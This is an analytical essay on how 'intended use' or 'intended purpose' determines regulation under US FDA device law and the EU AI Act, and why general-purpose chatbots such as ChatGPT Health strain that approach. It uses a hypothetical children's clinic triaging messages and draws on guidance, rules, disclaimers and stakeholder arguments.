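# Intended use, off-label use and general-purpose AI products

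## What a declared use does in product law, and why general-purpose AI strains it

A product's intended use is the purpose the law attributes to its maker. For decades, medical device regulators have determined what a maker is offering a product to do before deciding how risky it is or what evidence the maker must provide. Two physically identical products can therefore fall under quite different rules if their intended uses differ. EU and UK law calls the same idea "intended purpose", and the EU built its AI Act, in force since August 2024, largely around it.

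General-purpose AI products such as chatbots fit this approach badly. A chatbot's maker can describe it as an assistant for everyday tasks, but users decide with each request whether it drafts an invitation or interprets a blood test. A regulator can learn little from that description about who will rely on the product and for what.

### How intention makes a medical device

In the United States, section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, directs makers to that definition first in *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. The definition sets few limits on the type of object, which can be an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, or a component or accessory. But except for articles recognised in the official drug compendia, an object is a device only if its intended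 use is to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body.

Whether an app is a medical device can depend on what its maker intends it for, even when the code and hardware stay the same. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. If the maker intends the app to illuminate objects generally, it is not a medical device. But if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, the instrument doctors use to look into the eye, and device law applies.

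Intended use covers more than whether a product is medical. FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, includes any disease or condition and the patient population. An FDA training presentation gives adult and paediatric patients as an example of different populations. FDA judges intended use by "objective intent", which it infers from outward evidence such as the maker's statements and the product's design.

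The same reasoning keeps general-purpose goods out of device law. FDA's list of products it does not regulate includes apps that turn a phone into a magnifying glass, record audio or take notes, so long as their makers do not offer them for specifically medical purposes. A phone company also does not become a device manufacturer just because its phone can run another company's heart-monitoring app. The manufacturer is the company that specifies and markets the app.

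### From the declared use to the maker's duties

A declared use starts a chain of decisions, and each decision takes the earlier ones as given.

The declared use first determines whether the law applies, and small differences in it matter. Congress removed some software from the device definition in 2016, including certain programs for office administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce the requirements for other low-risk software, a practice it calls enforcement discretion. For example, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a doctor to consider. But it keeps oversight of a program with the same functionality that predicts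 an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the recommendation.

For products under oversight, the intended use then helps determine the risk class. Makers of Class I devices must meet general controls, such as registration, quality management and incident reporting. Makers of Class II devices must also meet special controls for the type of device, and must usually notify the agency before sale. Class III devices, which carry the highest risks, require approval before sale. A maker who takes the notification route must show, by comparing intended use and technology, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market.

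The declared use also affects testing. The agency decides what evidence it needs based on the specific use and design, so a maker that declares a use in adults has little reason to recruit children for its studies. Users then learn the declared use from the labelling (the label, instructions and accompanying material). For decision-support software that is to stay outside the device definition, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the purpose, the intended professional user and the patient population. It also recommends describing the underlying data, so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients.

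Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose, person or setting that its authorised labelling does not cover, such as using a device on a child when the labelling covers only adults. US law generally leaves that choice to the doctor. The term does not fit a product that no regulator has authorised, because the product has no authorised labelling. Any use of such a product outside what its maker says it is for is better called an undeclared use.

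The party that knows the product best states its intended use, so the regulator does not have to imagine everything a buyer might do with it. But whatever the statement leaves out is also missing from the classification, the tests and the labelling.

### The same idea in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies this method to software well beyond medicine. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page distinguish two main parties. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that subscribes to a chatbot is therefore a deployer, unlike a parent who consults the same chatbot at home.

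Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the setting and circumstances the provider has in mind. The evidence for this purpose comes from the instructions, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, so an advertisement can count as well as a manual. Article 3(13) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The provider therefore initially sets the boundary between the two when it defines the intended purpose.

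A great deal depends on which side of that border a use falls, because the Act places its strict product rules on "high-risk" systems and classifies them mainly by intended purpose. A system can enter the class by two routes:

- **Article 6(1) and Annex I.** The system is a safety component of a product that existing EU product legislation covers, or is itself such a product, and that legislation requires a third party to assess the product's conformity. The medical-device regulations are on the Annex I list.
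- **Article 6(2) and Annex III.** The system's purpose falls within a list of sensitive uses, which includes certain uses in biometrics, education and the triage of emergency patients. A provider can escape this route by documenting that its system meets the Act's conditions for posing no significant risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tied the Annex I route more closely to purpose. Under the regulation, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The recitals add that the provider determines that purpose, and that functions that serve only to assist users or provide convenience do not qualify. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

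Neither route carries obligations yet. The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

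### Why general-purpose AI has no single purpose

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. For example, a chatbot is a system that runs on a model, the trained network that generates its answers. The AI Act defines general-purpose models and systems by what they can do, but it classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what their providers intend them to be used for. Much of the difficulty comes from applying both kinds of definition to one product.

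A general-purpose model lacks a single purpose because its developer trains it on very broad data, often before anyone has chosen a task. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, observes that developers of foundation models do not generally intend them as medical devices, though a product built on one may well be a device. It gives the example of one foundation model used in both a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report.

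When another company builds a product on a model, the law can treat the model much as it treats a phone, because that company declares a use, tests the product for it and writes the labelling. A general-purpose AI system reaches the user without that stage. The user chooses the purpose, as an app developer would, but without testing the system or writing instructions, and may use it for something else a minute later.

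General-purpose AI weakens the link between a product's declared use and the duties that follow from it at several points. FDA acknowledges that it may struggle to assign a risk class when the intended use is not well defined, and that nobody can reasonably evaluate every input an open-ended product might receive. A generative product may not count as equivalent to an older device with the same declared use, because its technology is likely to raise different questions of safety. The output can also go beyond the declared use without any change in the user's purpose. For example, a tool for summarising consultations might hallucinate (generate false content) and present a diagnosis that the doctor never raised. FDA wrote the paper for discussion, not as policy.

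Declaring a very broad use, such as "general assistance", does not solve this problem. Hardly any use would clearly depart from such a declaration, but it doesn't specify which patients to test the product on or what risk to classify. A narrow declaration gives the regulator something definite to work with, but people can still use the product for everything else it can do.

### A running example

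In a hypothetical case, a company sells a chatbot for general tasks such as drafting letters, summarising documents and answering questions. It has tested the chatbot on adults, and no regulator has authorised it as a medical device. A children's clinic subscribes. Parents write to the clinic at all hours, and staff begin pasting their messages into the chatbot and asking it to rank them by urgency, so that a nurse can start with the children who need help soonest.

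The arrangement may work well for months, but how serious a symptom is can depend on the patient's age. A fever that an adult can sleep off may be an emergency in a newborn, and a ranking that suits adults could leave the newborn's parents waiting until the afternoon.

FDA treats software as a device if it analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. If the company had sold the chatbot to pick out the sickest children from a queue of messages, FDA would probably treat it as a device too, and the company would need evidence from children. In Europe, the system might count as high-risk, either as a medical device or as a tool for emergency triage, though a clinic's ordinary inbox may not amount to an emergency service. But the company has declared no medical use, so the clinic's use is undeclared rather than off-label.

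Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. Those roles could shift once the high-risk rules apply, because a party that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations (European Commission, *Article 25*). The parents and children are neither, and they may not know that a chatbot is involved.

### Two questions and four views

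The case raises the question of who should be responsible when a product causes harm in a use its maker did not declare. It also raises the question of whether anyone could have foreseen that use, among the product's many others, in enough detail to test for it, warn against it or block it.

Four views compete over what should decide the rules and the responsibility:

- **The maker's declaration.** The purpose that the maker states should determine which rules apply, and those who go beyond it should do so on their own responsibility.
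- **Design and marketing.** Regulators and courts should work out the purpose from how the maker built and promoted the product and from what it produces in use, even where a disclaimer points the other way.
- **The change of use.** Whoever turns a product to a new purpose should answer for that purpose as its maker would.
- **Capability.** The duties on a general-purpose model should depend on what the model is able to do, because no statement of purpose can mark out its uses in advance.

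## The view that the maker's declaration should decide

Of the four views, this one is closest to existing product law. The argument for it begins with what a maker can test before sale. To test a product, a company needs a task, a group of users or patients and a standard of success, all of which come from the declared use. A company that sells software for finding tumours on adults' chest scans can collect such scans and count the tumours the software misses. Nobody can test a chatbot on every question that people might type into it. If the law held the chatbot's maker responsible for all of them, the maker would learn what its duties had been only after something went wrong.

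People also look up symptoms on search engines, and FDA commissioner Marty Makary grouped chatbots with search engines in January 2026. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that he told Fox News the agency would not shut down a product "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" over one inaccurate result, though it would guard against major safety concerns. His remarks are not binding, and they leave open whether a chatbot that interprets one person's blood test is simply providing information.

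Access matters too. If the ability to explain a blood test were enough to bring a chatbot under device law, its maker would have to seek authorisation or, more cheaply, make the chatbot refuse such questions. If it refused, someone waiting two weeks for an appointment would get no explanation in the meantime. In return for that access, users have to understand that the chatbot is not their doctor. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, sees "some level of responsibility on people" to understand this.

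### What the US rule counts as intention

US law supports part of this view. Under the federal rule on devices, *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4; eCFR, 2021), FDA judges a product's intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling, or of their representatives.

The evidence can come from what those people communicate, including labelling claims, advertising, and oral or written statements such as a sales representative's remark. It can also come from the product's design or composition, or from the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances can include the maker knowing that people use the product for a purpose that appears in neither its labelling nor its advertising.

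Under a proviso, however, FDA may not attribute an unapproved new use to a firm "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that healthcare providers prescribe or use the device in that way. The proviso covers only devices that FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that are exempt from premarket notification, and it mentions only use by healthcare providers. A general chatbot that FDA has never authorised and that patients use falls outside it on both counts. Its maker therefore cannot rely on the proviso to stop FDA from giving weight to the maker's knowledge of medical use, though this doesn't mean that such knowledge turns the chatbot into a device.

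The proviso came out of a six-year dispute. A sentence in the older regulation required manufacturers who knew that people would use a device for a purpose other than the one it was offered for to supply adequate labelling for that other use. Shapiro (2021), in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, objects that doctors' off-label use is lawful, so the sentence exposed makers to penalties for lawful sales. FDA proposed to delete it in 2015, but the final rule of January 2017 kept it, in a form that Shapiro considers arguably stronger. After a petition and critical comments, FDA postponed the rule indefinitely in March 2018. It proposed a replacement in September 2020 and issued the present text, which omits the old sentence, in August 2021.

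On the same occasion, FDA rejected the strictest form of the declaration view, a commenter's argument that only promotional claims made in the marketplace can show intended use. FDA replied in the Federal Register notice *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". It took that point from the four dissenting justices in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), where the Supreme Court's majority left the question open. FDA also cited a 1976 House report, which allowed the government to consider how people use a product in deciding whether it is a device.

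The courts have been closer to the commenter's position than FDA's reply might suggest. With very limited exceptions, they have judged intended use by the claims a manufacturer makes in promoting its product, according to a National Law Review analysis of the regulation's older text. A manufacturer that controls its claims therefore has good reason to expect to control its product's intended use, although the regulation doesn't guarantee this.

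Supporters of the view are most troubled by the words "design or composition", which FDA added in 2021. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's briefing on consumer products, lists them among many kinds of possible evidence, including internal documents and a product's "well-known uses and abuses". Shapiro sees a conflict with the statute, which limits FDA's review of a device before sale to the intended use in the maker's proposed labelling. If the design suggests a harmful off-label use, FDA can require a warning but can't require the maker to obtain clearance for that use. Shapiro argues that FDA should not clear a design and later cite the same design as proof of an unlawful intention. This is a good argument for makers that have gone through review, but it is weaker for the maker of a general chatbot, who has never submitted a design or a label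 to FDA.

### Software that advises doctors and software that advises patients

Software may be exempt from device law even if its maker declares a medical purpose. In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device to exclude software that supports clinical decisions and meets four criteria. The table applies these criteria to a general chatbot, assuming its maker intends the medical use in question.

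| Statutory criterion | Chatbot for patients | Chatbot for doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from measuring systems | Meets it for typed symptoms or a single laboratory result; fails for a photo of a rash or a stream of glucose readings | Meets it for notes and written reports; fails for scans and heart traces |
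| 2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information | Symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines qualify; unverified web material may not | The same |
| 3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Fails, because the user is not a professional | Meets it if the chatbot offers options; fails if it replaces or directs the doctor's judgement |
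| 4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and not to rely mainly on it | Fails, because no professional reviews it | Doubtful for open-ended questions; fails for urgent ones |

The exemption requires all four, so a chatbot that gives patients medical recommendations cannot qualify. FDA states in its decision-support guidance that software functions offering recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Some of these functions may still fall under FDA's policies of not enforcing the rules against low-risk products. Whether software is exempt can therefore depend as much on its declared user as on its declared purpose.

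A chatbot for doctors may well qualify for the exemption, depending on the question it is asked. FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that uses a patient's arthritis diagnosis to list treatments in order of priority. A chatbot might do the same and name the guideline it followed. If the doctor then asks whether another patient is having a stroke, the answer supports a time-critical decision and fails the fourth criterion. FDA urges caution partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which it says is worse in urgent situations.

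The fourth criterion is hard for a general chatbot to meet, even when the decision isn't urgent. FDA recommends that the maker describe the required inputs, how it developed and validated the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. A maker can do this for a tool that recommends treatments for kidney failure, but it can hardly do so for every recommendation a chatbot might give. The exemption is therefore easier to get with a narrow declaration, which is what a supporter of this view would want.

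FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Critics of the 2022 version it replaced had accused the agency of inhibiting innovation by adding conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One change relaxes the policy on software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, such as a particular antibiotic. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if it otherwise meets the criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without first asking for public comment.

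On 6 January FDA also revised its policy on wellness products. Under *General Wellness* (2026), it does not intend to examine low-risk products whose makers intend them only for general wellness. The policy covers claims about subjects such as sleep, weight and stress, and claims that healthy habits may help people reduce the risk of certain chronic diseases or live well with them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software with purely general wellness aims is not a device, but if the maker links a habit to a chronic disease, the product depends on FDA's decision not to enforce the rules.

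Whether a product qualifies under FDA's policy depends largely on what its maker says about it. In FDA's example, a wristband that tracks activity and recovery and also reports blood pressure qualifies if the maker has validated the readings, but not if the maker's claims imply clinical use. A glucose sensor that pierces the skin, however, does not qualify because it is not low-risk, even if its maker warns diabetics not to use it. A product also falls outside the policy if its user interface or functions refer to specific diseases outside the permitted lifestyle claims, or include guidance meant to direct treatment.

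This policy covers only products whose intended uses are limited to wellness. A chatbot that helps a patient plan an earlier bedtime fits the policy, but the same chatbot will also name diseases when the patient lists symptoms. The policy also doesn't cover a doctor's use of the chatbot to help manage a patient's illness. Neither guidance covers the full range of health questions that people ask a general chatbot. The maker's best protection is to declare no medical purpose, because a product that is not a device needs no exemption.

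### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after FDA issued the two guidances. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and follows with a disclaimer: "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

In the announcement, OpenAI also invites users to connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. ChatGPT can then help them understand recent test results, prepare for appointments and plan their diet and exercise. One suggested question is "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI says it worked with more than 260 physicians, whose feedback shaped, among other things, how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician.

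The first release went to a small group of early users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In July, OpenAI began rolling out a revised version to users in the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). On its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI repeats the disclaimer and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately. The product can now also send updates unprompted, for example when a new medical record arrives or when it detects a new trend in the user's Apple Health data.

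OpenAI has said that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and this disclaimer matters a lot legally. The decision-support exemption doesn't apply because the users are patients. Tracking sleep and exercise looks like wellness, but explaining laboratory results in the light of someone's diagnoses and medications is much harder to classify that way. If the maker's declaration decides, neither difficulty matters. Even then, the disclaimer is incomplete, because the statutory definition of a device also covers products for mitigating or preventing disease, and the disclaimer mentions neither. Critics argue that the product is a device whatever OpenAI declares.

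OpenAI makes a similar declaration in its *Service terms* (2026), which state that none of its services is meant for diagnosing or treating illness and that customers must ensure any medical use complies with the law. Yet the company also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which its help page describes as suitable for clinical settings. The terms for that product tell users not to analyse medical images, or signals from measuring systems or diagnostic tests, and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about a patient. Those instructions closely match the first and fourth criteria of the decision-support exemption. A supporter of the declaration view can cite them as a sign that the law is working, since the maker has identified the legal limits and told customers about them. A sceptic will reply that the instructions took OpenAI little effort to write and do not prevent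 a doctor from uploading a scan.

A usage policy, which sets out the maker's contractual rules for customers, is also a declaration, though it mostly states what the product is not for. In October 2025 OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's alert, points out that the tools would work as before and that users could still ask them for medical advice. The firm reads the change as an attempt to limit liability.

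The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 has a narrower ban, which forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Someone who asks about their own rash doesn't breach that wording, but a company that builds an unsupervised symptom checker for the public probably does. OpenAI also requires human review before customers automate high-stakes medical actions. The company is more candid in the narrower ban than in the old one, which was inconsistent with inviting people to discuss their test results with its product. The new wording also places a duty on businesses that build tools for others, which can find a licensed professional more easily than a patient can.

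### Support in EU law

The AI Act supports this view more firmly than the US rule does, because Article 3(12) bases intended purpose entirely on the provider's own materials. Design can count through the technical documentation, but the definition has no equivalent to the US rule's "circumstances surrounding the distribution", which can include how customers actually behave.

The 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took the same approach by letting the provider determine whether a component has a safety function. According to the European Union's recitals, providers could not tell under the older definition whether their systems counted as safety components, and the high-risk class could have grown beyond what the risks justified. This reasoning is close to the planning argument for this view. Legislators kept an exception for components whose failure would endanger people, so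 they did not trust the declaration completely.

Legislators trusted the maker's declaration even less where they feared abuse. The same regulation bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a system whose provider never intended such output if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A supporter of the declaration view can accept this exception without giving up the rest of the view, because legislators named the harm in advance and a provider can test for it. The same reasoning would not support an open-ended duty to anticipate every medical use.

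### Choosing one's own regulation

If the declaration decides, the maker determines how much regulation its product gets, even though it has the most to gain from light regulation. A company can build a product that explains laboratory results, state that it isn't for diagnosis, and avoid the cost of proving that the explanations are right. Critics made this complaint about the disclaimer on ChatGPT Health as soon as it appeared, and Futurism called the disclaimer "ludicrously self-defeating".

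Supporters reply that a narrow declaration limits how a maker can market its product. A maker that disclaims diagnosis can't advertise the product for diagnosis, and under the US rule its advertisements and its sales staff's remarks count as evidence of intended use alongside the disclaimer. If it wants hospitals to buy the product as a diagnostic tool, it will eventually have to say so and accept the duties that follow. When its sales pitch contradicts its terms, the regulator can treat both as declarations and hold it to the more demanding one.

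They can also argue that if knowledge of a use were enough to create duties, a maker that studied how people used its chatbot would be collecting evidence against itself, and a maker could avoid the duties by never looking. The old knowledge sentence in the US regulation created that risk, and its removal lets makers of authorised devices monitor doctors' off-label use without fear that the knowledge alone will count as intention. Makers of general chatbots would need a similar assurance, which the present proviso does not give.

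The first reply is much stronger for ordinary products than for general-purpose AI. The maker of a surgical instrument has to tell surgeons what it does, or nobody will buy it. A chatbot's maker can say nothing about medicine and still gain users who discover that the chatbot answers medical questions, so it has little commercial reason to make a fuller declaration.

ChatGPT Health poses a different difficulty, because OpenAI invited people to bring their test results and said in the same announcement that the product isn't for diagnosis. Someone who wants the maker's declaration to decide must first say which of these statements is the declaration. Reading them together seems fairer than automatically giving priority to the disclaimer, but it also allows a regulator to find a purpose that the maker has expressly denied.

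### The clinic's chatbot

On this view, a children's clinic that ranks parents' messages with a general chatbot should be responsible for that use. The company declared no medical use, so it had no duty to test the chatbot on messages about children. The clinic chose the new purpose. It knows its patients' ages, employs nurses who can read the messages themselves, and could have bought a product tested for the task.

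Small changes in the facts could alter that result. If a sales representative had told the clinic that the chatbot was good at spotting the sickest child, that would be evidence of a medical purpose. If the company had only learned from support requests that clinics were using the chatbot to rank messages, a strict supporter of the view would still hold the clinic alone responsible. The US rule is less favourable to the company, because the chatbot has no authorisation and so the proviso doesn't protect its maker. Before 2021, the regulation could have required a device manufacturer with the same knowledge to supply labelling for the new use.

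A usage policy like OpenAI's wouldn't settle the matter, because the staff could reasonably believe that they were complying with it. The clinic isn't offering parents a tool that gives them advice, and a nurse reads the messages before anyone acts on them. But the ranking determines whose message the nurse reads first, so the newborn's parents wait because of an order that the company never tested and the clinic had no means of testing. Under the declaration view, the clinic is responsible, but nobody has a duty to find out beforehand whether the chatbot can recognise a dangerous fever in a newborn.

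## The view that design, marketing and output should decide

Supporters of this view would judge a product's intended use by how the company built and sold it, regardless of its terms of service. Suppose a firm sells a folding ladder with rubber feet and non-slip rungs, advertises it with a photograph of a man clearing his gutters, and prints "not for climbing" on the side. Supporters would say the ladder is still intended for climbing, since the firm chose the rungs and the photograph that lead people to buy it.

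The argument is stronger for a chatbot than for a ladder. If a disclaimer alone decided a chatbot's intended use, a company that had tested its chatbot and sought authorisation would compete for the same users against a company that had only added a disclaimer. Users also see the advertisement and the chatbot's answers long before they see the terms of service, if they ever do.

Even a manufacturer's sincere declaration of intended use is an unreliable guide to what a generative AI product does. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails (built-in limits such as refusals or filters). Regulators therefore have to examine the chatbot itself to find out what it does for patients.

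However, evidence from marketing, design and output can conflict. A company can advertise a chatbot only for writing letters and still release one that interprets a heart trace on request.

### The Commission's draft test

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 rely mostly on marketing and documents. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe the uses they envisage so that no ambiguity remains. Paragraph 12 deals with providers of multi-purpose and general-purpose systems who leave those uses open. An authority that followed it would proceed roughly like this:

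1. It reads everything the provider has written about the system. Besides the materials that Article 3(12) of the AI Act mentions, the European Commission lists contracts, terms of service and usage policies.
2. It asks whether those materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
3. It checks whether they consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses. If the presentation is broad and the limits are missing, the authority treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk.
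4. It considers whether such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. The Commission writes that the conclusion follows "in particular" in these cases, so it's unclear whether this is a further condition or a description of the plainest cases.
5. If the provider points to an exclusion, the authority compares it with everything else. A bare exclusion fails where the overall presentation, examples or positioning "effectively provides for or promotes such uses".

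A clause in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider advertises. Article 3(12) lists promotional material alongside the instructions and gives neither priority, so a provider that advertises a use has specified it, and a clause elsewhere only contradicts the advertisement. The Commission gives such clauses some weight, but it wants any limit "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". The provider still makes the first assessment of its own system, under the supervision of national authorities.

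Hiring is a good test case because recruitment is on the Annex III list. Three companies could sell chatbots that run on the same model and will rank forty job applications if someone asks.

One company advertises "an assistant for every task at work" and doesn't mention hiring or any other high-risk use in any of its documents. Its chatbot is still high-risk under paragraph 12, because "every task" includes hiring and the company hasn't excluded it.

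Another company forbids using its chatbot for recruitment decisions in its terms, but on its website a personnel manager describes how the chatbot reduced a pile of applications to a shortlist. That chatbot is high-risk too, despite the clause. Real products come close to this example. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions when marketing their products.

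The remaining company sells its chatbot for drafting and summarising. Its terms, instructions, technical documentation and sales pages all prohibit customers from using it to assess job applicants, borrowers or students, or for anything else on the list, and no advertisement suggests otherwise. This chatbot stays outside the high-risk class. The exclusions have to cover the whole list, because if the company excluded only hiring, the chatbot could still be classed as high-risk for its use in credit scoring.

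The last chatbot would still rank the forty applications. Paragraph 12 requires the materials to limit the use, and the Commission does not mention refusals or filters there. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, another law firm's commentary, is stricter and warns that contractual carve-outs need "coherent operational substance". Authorities may come to apply the paragraph that way, but its wording requires documents that agree with one another.

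The consultation on these draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version, so there is no revised paragraph 12 yet to compare with the draft. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), dated 24 November, covers that month's meetings of the AI Act's advisory bodies and a new draft template for deployers, but reports no adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) mentions no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

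### Whether foreseeability can widen a purpose

Paragraph 12 seems to conflict with paragraph 10. In paragraph 10, the Commission places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but in paragraph 12 it gives the foreseeability of a use as a reason for placing that use inside. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained in July 2026 that companies will struggle to distinguish the two, and that uses evolve and nobody can define them all in advance.

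The conflict is smaller than it looks, because misuse has to depart from the intended purpose and a foreseeable use may not. The maker of a bread knife can foresee that people will cut bread with it, which is its intended purpose. Foreseeability alone therefore can't show whether a use is misuse. Under paragraph 12, that depends on the provider's own materials. A recruiter who uses the product to rank applicants is misusing it if those materials consistently exclude hiring, however predictable that use was. But if the materials exclude nothing, the recruiter has no stated purpose to depart from.

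The paragraphs would contradict each other if an authority treated foreseeability alone as enough to establish an intended purpose. It might reason that hiring was part of the carefully limited chatbot's purpose because anyone could foresee recruiters using it. Every foreseeable misuse would then be an intended use, and the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13) would cover nothing. This is not the natural reading, because the sentence on foreseeability follows one about providers who set no consistent limits. The Commission could rule it out by adding that foreseeability matters only where a provider has set no such limits.

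The word "consistently" is a harder problem. Suppose a company excludes hiring in its terms but advertises the product with the line "ask it anything" and never shows a recruiter. If "consistently" means that every limit must appear in all materials, the exclusion fails. If it means only that the company must not promote an excluded use, the exclusion may hold, depending on whether "ask it anything" promotes hiring. The choice of reading could therefore decide whether a recruiter is using the product as intended or misusing it, and whether the company has all of the high-risk duties or none. The German chamber asks for sample wording, examples on both sides of the line and a checklist of the minimum a provider must state. These requests are fair, and the Commission could grant them without dropping the paragraph.

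A provider could also use the text of the Act to challenge the paragraph. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's information, so a provider whose documents never mention recruitment might argue that it never specified that use. The argument is decent if the provider described a few tasks and forgot to exclude others, but poor if it promised help with everything. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

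### Does the general-purpose category collapse?

When the consultation closed, business groups warned that the draft could classify general-purpose AI as high-risk, as Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, gives the fullest version of the objection.

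In its consultation reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA told the Commission that paragraphs 11 and 12, together with a later paragraph on complex systems, "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". It gave its reasons in September in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). BSA argues that a general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes, so no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use. If a system is high-risk unless its provider prevents all such uses, BSA says, classification depends on what the system can do, although the Act makes it depend on what the system is for. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses.

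In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, writing as abeldantas, calls this objection a straw man. He reads paragraph 12 as covering only systems whose providers present them as able to do anything and don't genuinely exclude the high-risk uses, not all capable systems. He also rejects the argument that providers cannot constrain their models, since they have already trained them to refuse to give instructions for making bombs. In his view, a provider can comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that excludes those uses.

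He is right about the text. BSA writes that a provider must prevent high-risk uses, but the Commission writes that the provider's materials must limit or exclude them. Paragraph 12 gives different answers for the three hiring chatbots, even though they run on one model and can do the same things, so it is not a true capability test. ACT, a trade association for small software businesses, cites the paragraph in its own favour in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow, clearly limited product does not become high-risk because of the broader abilities of the underlying model.

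The comparison with bomb-making is less convincing. A request for a bomb recipe is usually recognisable, and few customers lose anything when a chatbot refuses it. But ranking job applications resembles ranking suppliers' quotes, and a chatbot that refused to compare CVs might also refuse to help an applicant improve one. Blocking high-risk uses would therefore harm ordinary users more than his example suggests, although paragraph 12 as drafted doesn't require such blocking.

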